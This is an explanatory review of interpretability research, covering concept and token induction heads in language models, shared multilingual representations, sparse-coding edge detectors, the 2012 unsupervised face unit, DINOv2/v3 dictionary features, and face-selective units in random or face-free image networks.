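Copying one token at a time works poorly for translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for heads that copy whole words.

Their prompts began with random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing," which splits into w, ax and wing. The same random tokens then appeared after a line break, followed by "w." They made a corrupted version with different tokens in the first half, which left nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the intact prompt, inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt, and checked whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that copies only the next token would help predict "w," so a head that also helps predict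 "ax," the "next-next" token, is probably carrying more of the word.

The head's concept copying score is the average of

P(c₂ | corrupted prompt with the head's output inserted) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)

where c₂ is the second token of the word. The average covers 1,024 names, such as "Paul Chambers." A similar token copying score uses random tokens and the probability of the very next one.

The researchers calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads scored high on both, and the two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. Each head had a tiny effect on its own. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, about ten times as much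 as the next head.

A head might score well just because it copies several tokens at a time, whatever they are. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effects were at least three times smaller than for names. But names, unlike the random sequences, are also frequent strings, so the score alone can't show whether a head carries a name's meaning or only a familiar sequence of tokens.

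The two kinds of heads also attend to different tokens. If the next word is "windowpane," split into window, p and ane, token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane." The earlier erasure experiments suggested that models assemble a word from its pieces at its last token. In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept copying scores correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of a word. These correlations account for about 40 and 19 percent of the variation, so where a head attends only partly predicts what it copies. Some heads attend to both the next token and the last token of a word.

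### Disabling each kind of head

To test what the heads do, the researchers gave each model a list of ten numbered words and the start of a matching second list to continue. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with those heads' average outputs on ordinary text. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

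| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalizing English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either change because it can use their spelling or their meaning. The researchers compare this with a theory of reading in which people can either sound out a word or recognize it whole. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot," apparently because the patient could still access the word's meaning but not its spelling.

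The models behaved a little like this patient when asked to copy whole passages. With 32 token heads disabled, about 3 percent of all its heads, Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that did the same thing. These are selected examples, and the researchers chose 32 because disabling that many heads produced paraphrases without preventing copying altogether. When OLMo and Pythia were given a list of English words to copy with 32 token heads disabled, they reproduced none of them.

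The separation is weaker in some other cases. Disabling token heads in Pythia also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. In OLMo, disabling concept heads also hurt nonsense copying. Disabling Llama-2's concept heads did less damage to translation when the French words were a single token long, presumably because a token head can help when the next token is the whole word.

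### Whether concept heads develop from token heads

Some of OLMo's strongest concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that they began as token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. Even a clear sequence wouldn't show that a model has to learn token copying first.

Şahin and colleagues tested this by reducing the training signal for copying tokens. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model normally and a second model, called Hapax, without any signal from tokens that completed a repeat of an earlier pair. After 5,000 steps, the normal model correctly continued repeated random sequences 94 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for Hapax. A control model trained without signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens also scored about 94 percent, so the drop came from which tokens were excluded.

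Hapax and the normal model nevertheless had similar concept copying scores at the end of training. Hapax was also slightly better at translating single words into English, with 6.1 percent accuracy compared with 4.3 percent. Concept heads therefore don't seem to depend on strong token copying, though both models were very poor translators. One head in Hapax still developed the attention pattern typical of token induction, so the experiment didn't remove token induction completely.

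Language models can also do verbatim copying outside the attention heads. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a separate component for it. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copied random sequences better than ordinary models while using 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

### The same meaning in several languages

If concept heads carry meanings, their outputs should also work in other languages. Feucht and colleagues tested this with two prompts, one translating a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian and the other translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they inserted the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, Llama-2-7b tended to produce the Chinese word for "child." The effect was strongest when they inserted the outputs of 80 heads.

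Other heads, called function vector heads, affected the language of the answer. They carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Moving their outputs from a French-English prompt to a German-Russian one made the model translate the original word into English instead of Russian. However, the separation between heads for meaning and heads for language is incomplete. The same change failed to produce Italian in the Japanese-Chinese prompt, and in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top function vector head.

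In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested shared meanings without selecting particular heads. They averaged EuroLLM-1.7B's internal activity for one noun over translations between many languages, then inserted the average while the model was translating a different noun between two other languages. They repeated this at 26 checkpoints from the model's training. For most language pairs, the inserted activity produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, even early in training. The model had learned to copy words by the second checkpoint, and at first it often copied when it should have translated.

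Some of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity. The French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "attorney," and averaging over languages that use separate words removed the "avocado" meaning. The benefit was greatest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese, and smaller still for Russian, roughly in line with their shares of the training data. Results were also worse for rare words. A common error was to output a related word, such as "dress" for "skirt," which suggests that the representation sometimes captured the general meaning but not the exact word.

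In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the antonym of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million dictionary features and mapped how those features influenced one another. The maps were similar in the three languages. Shared features represented "small" and "antonym," while other features tracked the language of the prompt.

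They then changed each part separately in the original model:

- Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt produced a synonym in whichever language the prompt used.
- Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the antonym of "hot" in the same language.
- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

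The synonym change worked only when the researchers made the new features about four times as strong as normal, so the result doesn't show that the features would have the same effect at normal strength. The sharing across languages was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the maps, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three maps.

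To see how widespread this was, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model paragraphs and their translations and compared which features were active. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. However, their mapping method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, and an important step between "antonym" and "large" seems to depend on attention. The maps therefore can't show whether Claude has concept heads like Llama's.

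### Whether the shared space is really English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever language they are using. They converted the activity in intermediate layers into words as if each layer were the last. For meaningful words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, something close to the English word appeared in earlier layers than the word in the sentence's own language.

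A shared representation could look English in this test just because it is most strongly connected to English output. Lindsey and colleagues found such a connection in Claude, where shared features for "large" often promoted the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages. They conclude that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output. Schut and colleagues also found that directions computed from English text steered the models more effectively than directions from the language in use. A stronger connection to English output explains this result less well.

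The EuroLLM results also weigh against a purely English space. When the output was Chinese or Russian, activity from an English copying task worked no better than activity averaged over other languages. The comparison isn't quite fair to English, because averaging over many language pairs may have removed noise that remained in the activity from a single task. How far a model leans towards English may also depend on how much English it trained on.

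Even a shared representation can depend on which languages a model has learned. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models that learned English together with different second languages. The second language changed how English concepts related to one another, and different second languages could move the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes representations of different languages as partly entangled.

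### From words to richer concepts

The evidence that language models represent word meanings as abstract concepts is strongest on two of the four tests, transfer and causal use. Activity from one pair of languages works in another pair without retraining, and disabling the concept heads harms translation. Invariance is only partial, because English keeps some advantages and the choice of training languages affects how concepts are arranged.

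None of these experiments checked how much of the sharing could come from word co-occurrence alone. Words with the same meaning have similar neighbors, and EuroLLM's training data included translated texts, which link words across languages directly. A learner that groups words by the contexts they fit would also be expected to confuse "skirt" with "dress".

These studies also use "concept" narrowly. Feucht and colleagues use it for multi-token words and names, and Körner and colleagues tested only nouns. Neither covers relations between words, but the antonym features in Claude suggest that a model can represent at least one such relation independently of language.

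In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the concept heads' weights to extract part of Llama-2-7b's activity for each word, then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. When the only possible answers were words in the task, this method was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the unfiltered activity. The token heads' weights worked better for changes in spelling, such as from "code" to "coding." But the arithmetic failed for many richer relations, including the one between national parks and their locations. Some relations may be too complex for this arithmetic, so the failures don't show that the model lacks them.

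Negation is another concept that doesn't name a thing. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) calls the evidence for language-neutral representations mixed, and notes that earlier work found negation features to be only weakly shared between languages.

A model may also be able to copy a meaning but still need a matching string to find it. In the dual-route experiments, repeated tokens or list numbers indicated where to copy from. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested models with questions that described a passage without using any of its words. Models from 2023 and 2024 found the passage 95 percent of the time when it was near the question, but at most 16 percent of the time in tests at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters had the same problem. All the models could still find distant passages that shared a distinctive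 word with the question.

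## From edges to a face detector in networks trained without labels

Language models start from tokens, which are already chunks of text, whereas image networks start from pixels. The same block of pixels almost never appears twice, but photographs share looser patterns such as edges, which are lines where brightness changes sharply. The outlines of cheeks, branches and roofs all produce edges.

### Why a sparse code consists of edges

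In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that a learner can find edges by looking for a way to describe each image with only a few patterns. Their method approximates a patch I as a sum of stored patterns φᵢ, each with a strength aᵢ. It keeps the following cost as low as possible:

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first part adds up the squared reconstruction error over all pixels. The second penalizes spreading activity over many patterns, where λ sets the size of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. One choice for S is S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, the values of S add up to 1.61 for strengths of 2 and 0, and to 2.20 for two strengths of 1.41, although the squares of the strengths have the same total in both cases.

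For each patch, the method finds the strengths that minimize E, then adjusts the patterns:

Δφᵢ = ηaᵢ(I − Σ aⱼφⱼ)

The bracket contains the reconstruction error. With a single pattern of length 1 and no penalty, the update is exactly Oja's rule, which finds the leading principal component. The results look very different with many patterns and a penalty.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs, after evening out the strength of coarse and fine detail in the images. Nearly all the patterns became short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and width. They resembled the stimuli that simple cells respond to at an early stage of the mammalian visual cortex.

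Most principal components of photographs are instead wavy patterns that cover the whole patch. Edges exist only where the phases of the waves in an image line up, but scrambling the phases and keeping the amplitudes gives components that look identical. The components therefore can't depend on edges. A sum of many waves can reproduce an edge, but one pattern with the right position and angle does it with a single large strength, which makes the penalty smaller. Any one patch contains few of the possible edges, so most of the other strengths stay near zero.

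The features the method learns depend on its training data. When Olshausen and Field trained it on artificial images made of a few isolated pixels, or of a few gratings that filled the image, it recovered the pixels or the gratings instead of edges.

An edge pattern is the visual counterpart of a common string such as "th." It recurs across many images, and one number, its strength, can stand in for many pixel values. The entropy of the strengths, the average number of bits needed to encode each one, fell from 4.6 before training to 4.0 afterwards. Unlike a string, an edge pattern can be present to any degree. The code is also only approximate, with a remaining error of 10 percent of the variance in the images.

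### Combining edges and tolerating shifts

Olshausen and Field left open whether the remaining statistical structure of images could explain the later stages of vision. One way to find out is to feed the edge responses to another layer of filters. A nonlinear step, such as pooling, has to come between the two layers, because two linear filters in a row are equivalent to one.

Suppose two copies of an edge filter sit side by side. An edge under the left one gives responses of 3 and 0. If the edge moves under the right one, they become 0 and 3. A pooling unit that outputs the square root of the sum of their squares gives 3 both times, so the next layer receives the same signal.

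A filter in that next layer can combine a pooled vertical edge on the left with a pooled horizontal edge at the top, so it responds most to a corner. The combination is a soft "and," because one very strong edge can make up for a weak one. Pooling the corner detectors makes them tolerant of shifts too, and further rounds of filtering and pooling build detectors for larger shapes. Filtering thus stores chunks, and pooling forms categories. The networks that learned the Random Hierarchy Model also alternated between combining and merging, but they had to learn which rows to merge, whereas here the designer decides which units to pool together.

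### Faces learned from pictures of faces

In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues built a convolutional network of this kind. Each pooling unit turns on when any filter unit in its small block does. The researchers trained the layers one at a time, each on the output of the layer below.

When trained on natural scenes, the first layer learned edges, and many units in the second layer responded to contours, corners and angles. Without the penalty that kept most units inactive, the first layer did not learn oriented edges.

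They then kept the edge layer and trained two new layers on up to 100 pictures from a single category of the Caltech-101 collection, such as faces. When the pictures were faces, the second layer learned parts of faces, and the third combined them into patterns that resembled whole faces. To measure how specific the units were, the researchers tested how well each one distinguished faces from motorbikes and cars. The average area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

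The training data didn't mark where the face was in each picture, but every picture had one, which is equivalent to giving them all the same label. The faces were also aligned, as a later paper by Le and colleagues pointed out. If every face has the same position and size, a unit that covers one region receives a left eye in picture after picture, and the mouth is always the same distance below it. In ordinary photographs, an eye can appear anywhere and at any size, and most regions contain no eye. A learner then has to find which patches belong together, work that the people who assembled this collection had already done.

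Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by training on an unlabeled mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and airplanes. The second layer learned some parts that belonged to one category and some that several categories shared, while the third layer's features were more specific to particular objects. The network could therefore separate the four categories without labels, but people had still chosen four very different kinds of object and pictures that featured them.

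### Ten million video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues removed most of this help. They took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and scaled it to 200 by 200 pixels. Faces appeared at many positions, sizes and angles, and no labels marked which frames contained one.

Their nine-layer network repeated a three-layer stage three times. Each stage had a filtering layer, a pooling layer, and a local contrast normalization layer, which adjusted each response relative to its neighbors. The filters in the first stage each covered 18 by 18 pixels. Unlike Lee and colleagues' filters, these did not share weights across positions, which let the network learn tolerance to changes other than shifts. The network had about a billion connections, compared with around 10 million parameters in other large networks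 of the time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

Each stage learned to rebuild its own input x while keeping few pools active:

minimize Σ [ ‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²) ]

W₁ contains the filters, W₂ turns their responses back into an approximation of the input, and Hⱼ specifies which filters belong to pool j. ε is a small constant, and λ was 0.1. Training reduced the sum of the three stages' losses.

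The pools were fixed, but the second term influenced which filters ended up in the same pool. If two filters both respond at strength 3, they add √18, or about 4.2, to this term when they share a pool and 6 when they don't. Training therefore tends to put filters that are active on the same images into the same pool.

The researchers then searched the trained network for a face detector, using a test set of 13,026 pictures of faces and about 24,000 pictures of other things. For each unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the most accurate one. The table shows the best unit and the comparisons.

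| Detector | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8 |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0 |
| Best unit in a one-layer network | 71.0 |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 |
| Best unit without contrast normalization | 78.5 |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7 |

The pictures that activated the best unit most strongly were faces. The researchers also adjusted an artificial image until it activated the unit as much as possible, and the result looked like a face. Other units distinguished cat faces from unrelated pictures with about 75 percent accuracy and human bodies with about 77 percent. The best linear filters reached about 68 percent.

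### How much the face unit shows

The unit's accuracy of 81.7 percent means about 6,800 errors on 37,000 pictures. Always answering "no face" would produce about 13,000 errors, roughly twice as many. This accuracy is remarkable for a unit that was never trained to detect faces, but the unit would make a poor practical detector.

The network's advantage over linear filters is smaller. Each filter was a random patch from the training images, and its response was its similarity to the test picture. A single well-chosen patch was right 74 percent of the time. The nine-layer network improved on this by about eight points, making 30 percent fewer errors. Depth alone doesn't explain the gain, since ordinary autoencoders with three and six layers reached only 72.3 and 70.9 percent.

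Le and colleagues chose both the unit and its threshold on the test set, which makes the score somewhat optimistic. With 37,000 pictures, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, so even the luckiest of 100,000 equally good units would gain only about a point. The comparison filters had the same advantage. A more serious problem is that all the faces came from one photo collection and all the other pictures from another, so the unit may have responded to differences in framing or lighting between the two. Le and colleagues also needed labels to find the face-selective unit, although training had produced it without them.

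Faces seem to have been rare in the training data. A standard face detector found them in less than 3 percent of 100,000 sampled patches, each 60 by 60 pixels. The share of frames with faces could be higher, because each frame contains many such patches. Even if only one frame in a hundred had a face, the network would have received 100,000 images with faces, far more than the hundred or fewer that Lee and colleagues used.

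The strongest evidence that the unit learned from faces comes from an experiment that left them out of training. When the researchers removed every training image in which a face detector found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell by about nine points, to below that of the best linear filter. The unit's selectivity alone would not show that it learned from faces, because some networks develop face-selective units without seeing any in training. However, removing those images also removed the hair, necks and living rooms that tend to appear with faces, which may account for some of the drop.

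To test invariance, Le and colleagues shifted and resized ten face pictures and used ten sequences of heads turning in depth. The unit's average response held up well over a range of these changes. A unit that stored a single picture would probably respond less consistently, but ten faces is a very small sample, and an average can hide faces on which the unit failed.

They didn't disable the unit to see what the network would lose, but they did train a similar network on unlabeled images and then fine-tune it to recognize 22,000 kinds of objects. Its accuracy was 15.8 percent, compared with 13.6 percent without the unlabeled training. The learned features were therefore useful as a group, but this result is little evidence about the role of any one unit.

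### How curves become dog heads

Le and colleagues showed that a face unit existed but not how the earlier layers produced it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces in detail how edges can lead to objects in another network, InceptionV1. That network was trained with labels, so the paper can't show what networks learn without them.

InceptionV1 has a family of units that detect curves, each at a different angle. The weights from a simpler curve detector to a full one are arranged in a curve. They are positive wherever a short piece of curve would lie along the longer one, and negative for pieces that bend the opposite way. Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set all the weights by hand and get similar curve detectors.

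The network recognizes dog heads through two parallel pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other over several layers, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. Some units respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. The network merges the two orientations only after checking how the parts are arranged, whereas a cruder network could look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. This merging resembles pooling, except that training determined which units to merge.

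One unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car unit. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Searching unit by unit, as in 2012, can therefore miss a concept spread over many units.

The researchers had much stronger evidence for the curve detectors than for the dog-head pathways, which they had not yet tested by editing the weights. They found similar curve detectors in several other image networks, but said they had only anecdotal evidence that different networks develop the same features.

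### Parts and faces in DINOv2 and DINOv3

Many image networks now learn without labels and without reconstructing pixels. DINOv2, from Meta, trains a student network to match a teacher's output on different crops of the same picture. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the student also learns to predict the teacher's output for hidden patches, much as data2vec does. DINOv3 extends the method to about 1.7 billion images from a curated collection, so some human selection remains.

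Researchers usually study these networks with sparse autoencoders, which don't require each concept to have its own unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the largest manual survey of the features these autoencoders learn, covering about 6,600 from DINOv2, the caption-trained model CLIP, and a transformer trained with labels. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than single units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result from a small automated comparison, with success rates of 74 percent for features and 28 percent for units.

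In the label-trained transformer, early features tracked colors and lines, and later ones tracked object parts and objects. The transformer cuts each picture into a grid of patches, and one early feature detected L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a single patch. The second layer had curve detectors for every angle. A feature in the fifth layer detected the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

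The same researchers linked features from layer to layer and kept only those that most influenced the final answer. For DINOv2, these features retained about 85 percent of the score for the right class, averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with 28 percent for random features. This suggests that the features help produce the answer.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) found a cluster of features in DINOv2 for animal ears, eyebrows and cheeks. It also found separate features for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws. Its method requires each dictionary entry to be a mixture of activity patterns that occur in the network, because ordinary sparse autoencoders can give different dictionaries each time they are trained.

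Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used the same method to build a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2 and measured which entries mattered for particular tasks. The 50 that mattered most for dividing a picture into regions all responded to the edges of objects, such as the outlines of limbs or towers, whereas the edge detectors learned by sparse coding respond to any sharp change in brightness.

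Some of the most important entries for recognizing objects were what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. For example, in a picture of a rabbit, one is active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, but it disappears when the researchers mask the rabbit out. It depends on an object in another part of the picture, so it can't be a simple background detector. A heat map of its activity would still suggest that the network recognizes rabbits by their surroundings.

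In *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models*, Al-Zyoud and El Saddik (2026) tested whether DINOv3 responds similarly to the same part of different people's faces. In pictures of two people, they matched each patch of one face to the patch of the other with the most similar activity in DINOv3. They then checked whether both patches came from the same part of the face, using part labels from a separate program. Over 200 pairs, 83.0 percent of the matches were correct, compared with 23.0 percent for random matching.

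Skin and hair make up about 92 percent of the patches, so the overall figure barely reflects how well the smaller parts were matched. In layer 18 of 24, matches were right 92 percent of the time for noses, 88 for mouths, about 59 for eyebrows, and 44 and 69 for the two eyes. Random matching would score under 2 percent on each. Matching a left eye to a right eye counts as an error, which probably explains some of the low eye scores. DINOv3 averaged 69 percent over the six small parts, and CLIP averaged 43.

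Al-Zyoud and El Saddik also report that layer 18 separates the parts far better than the last layer. In layer 18, patches from the same part were 4.93 times as similar as patches from different parts, compared with 1.48 times in the last layer. But they subtracted the average activity from layer 18 in a way they did not for the last layer, which alone can raise this ratio. The overall matching accuracy was almost the same for the two layers, at 83.0 and 82.3 percent.

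A face detector had first cropped every picture to the face, so the eyes were in roughly the same place each time. Lee and colleagues' network had similar help. The activity of these networks also carries information about position, so some patches may have matched because of where they were instead of what they showed. But CLIP's lower score suggests that rough information about layout isn't enough to score well. The experiment tests whether DINOv3 distinguishes the parts of a face, but not whether it distinguishes faces from other things, because every picture contained a face.

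### Fragments of concepts

The separate entries for ears, cheeks and paws may partly reflect how sparse autoencoders work. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that a standard sparse autoencoder processes each patch independently. Shuffling the patches of a picture would leave its training loss unchanged, so the loss does not favor one entry that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered pieces. The paper's maps of DINOv2 features often have holes in the middle of the object.

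They therefore added a loss term that encourages neighboring patches to share entries, and a separate component for small local details. On artificial data with known concepts, this version recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its features covered whole regions more often and matched labeled concepts better, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

It is also hard to tell which dictionary is best. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer what a feature detects from captions of the patches that activate it, and then to predict the feature's activity on other pictures. They scored these predictions and checked the score against people's judgments in a user study. On dictionaries for DINOv2 and two other networks, the usual quality measures did not correlate with this score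 or with one another.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead compared features with people's labels for bird photographs, such as "striped belly." They also used an image editor to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matching features changed too. For CLIP, the features identified the attributes much less well than probes trained with the labels, so the network contained information that the dictionary didn't isolate. For both CLIP and DINOv2, enlarging a dictionary could make its features respond less reliably to the edits.

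## Why some units in image networks respond to faces

Le and colleagues' network, trained on video frames, had a unit that responded more to faces than to other pictures. The unit's accuracy at detecting faces fell when they removed faces from the training images. Such a unit has not necessarily learned what a face is, because face-selective units also appear in networks trained on pictures without faces, and even in untrained networks with random weights.

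### Measuring selectivity

Suppose a unit's average response is 6 to faces, 5 to clocks, and 1 each to chairs, flowers and hands. Its average response to the four kinds of object is 2. A common selectivity index divides the difference between the two averages by their sum:

(6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5

A unit that responds equally to faces and objects scores 0, and one that responds only to faces scores 1.

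This index ignores how much the responses vary from picture to picture. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, use a version that takes the variation into account:

FSI = (R_face − R_nonface) / √((σ²_face + σ²_nonface) / 2)

R is an average response and σ is a standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 4, the example unit scores 1. If the responses also follow a bell curve and there are equal numbers of face and object pictures, the best threshold would sort only 69 percent of the pictures correctly. A clearly face-selective unit can therefore still be a poor face detector.

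Averaging over all objects also hides the strong response to clocks. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the response to faces by the response to the next most effective category. For the example unit, this ratio is 6/5, or 1.2, but it would be 6 if the researchers had not included clocks. Any measure of selectivity depends on which objects researchers compare with faces.

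### Face units in random networks

Baek and colleagues randomly set the weights of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, and then looked for face-selective units. They used 200 pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with similar brightness, contrast, size and position across categories. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any other category.

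In the fifth layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units, about 0.6 percent, passed this test. Chance variation in the sample of pictures would explain at most 43. The units also responded more to faces from other collections, including computer-generated ones, and their average selectivity was comparable to that of face cells in monkeys.

Some units probably respond to faces because pictures of faces resemble one another. A random unit computes an arbitrary function of the picture, which tends to give similar values for similar pictures. With thousands of units, some will happen to give higher values for faces than for anything else. The same should happen for other categories with a consistent, simple shape, and Baek and colleagues found that it did. One of their analyses covered 465 units selective for faces and 772 selective for horns. They also tested 1,000 categories from ImageNet,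 a large collection of labeled photographs, and found selective units for 39. Categories whose pictures formed tighter clusters in the network's activity tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59).

Baek and colleagues found that the face-selective units responded less to faces that were turned upside down, or cut into small patches and rearranged. They conclude that the units respond to whole faces and not just to parts. But they had picked these units out of 43,264 for their strong response to upright, intact faces, so a weaker response to altered faces is not very surprising.

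The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect faces from the random network's activity. It did almost as well with only the face-selective units as with the whole layer. It did about equally well with units selective for other objects, so those units also carried the information needed to detect faces.

Random selectivity doesn't explain the 2012 detector, because before training, the best unit in that network was barely better than always answering "no face." The researchers also trained ten copies of AlexNet in each of three ways and found that training can remove selectivity.

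| Training pictures | Face-selective units | Average selectivity compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| 500 ImageNet categories without recognizable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| All 1,000 ImageNet categories | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet plus a category of faces | 3,585 | Higher |

Even training on the full ImageNet collection, which contains many faces but has no category for them, lowered average face selectivity. Only training the network to recognize faces raised it.

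### Training without faces

Xu and colleagues removed faces from ImageNet more thoroughly. A face-detection program screened the pictures first, and then two people checked for faces of humans and other primates, including drawings and toys. This left 662,619 training pictures in 736 categories. The researchers trained an AlexNet on them and compared it with a standard AlexNet. They looked at whole channels, each of which is one filter applied at every position in the picture.

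| | Standard AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels in layer 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces ÷ response to next category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Accuracy at recognizing faces as faces | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Weaker response to upside-down faces | Yes | No |

The researchers obtained the two accuracy figures by using labeled faces to train a new classifier on each network's fifth layer. Five more networks trained without faces each developed one or two face-selective channels, so the result was not due to chance in a single network. Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from other objects can be combined to represent faces. The network trained without faces also represented faces and bowling pins more similarly than the network trained with faces did.

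The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of faces. The standard network trained on almost twice as many pictures, and removing pictures with faces also removes many pictures of things people wear and hold. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) reports that 17 percent of ImageNet's 1.4 million pictures contain at least one face, although only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people. Faces appear in 59 percent of clothing pictures and 48 percent of musical instrument pictures, compared with under 2 percent of bird pictures.

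A network trained to recognize the objects in ImageNet has usually had many faces in its training data. This is a problem for the first experiment in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes five networks as having no exposure to human faces, because ImageNet's organizers had blurred the faces in its pictures. But the blurred version dates from 2021, and the researchers used standard weights from PyTorch, a software library that had offered trained versions of these designs for years. The networks had probably been trained on about 200,000 pictures with visible faces.

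Zhao and colleagues' second experiment is a better control. They trained the same five network designs on Caltech-256, a smaller image collection, after removing all pictures of people, and trained another set of networks with pictures of animals removed too. They then froze all but the final layer of each network and trained that layer to separate faces from objects. The layer learned to do this with high accuracy whether or not the earlier training had included animals.

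However, when they tested the networks trained without animals on objects from a different collection, the networks classified 24 to 41 percent of the pictures as faces. Most of that collection's categories are animals, so animal faces may account for some of these mistakes. The final layer may also have learned to distinguish one photo collection from another, which was a possible weakness of the 2012 test too.

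*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment in which monkeys were raised without seeing faces, with caregivers wearing masks for the animals' first year. The monkeys developed brain regions selective for hands, bodies and scenes, but not for faces. According to Xu and colleagues, the part of the brain where face regions normally form still showed weak and variable face selectivity. Their networks showed roughly the same pattern: training on other objects was enough for weak face selectivity, but strong selectivity appeared only when the training data included faces.

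### Separate parts for faces and objects

None of these experiments disabled the face-selective units, so they don't show whether the networks need them. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They trained VGG16, a network with 16 layers of adjustable weights, to identify 1,714 people and to sort other photographs into 423 object categories. The network learned both tasks at once, and nothing in its design separated them.

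The researchers disabled filters in the trained network to see which ones each task depended on. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces mainly damaged face identification, and removing those that mattered most for objects mainly damaged object recognition. The network had developed two partly separate systems. The researchers also trained networks on each task alone, and each did poorly on the other task, which may be why separate systems helped the network trained on both.

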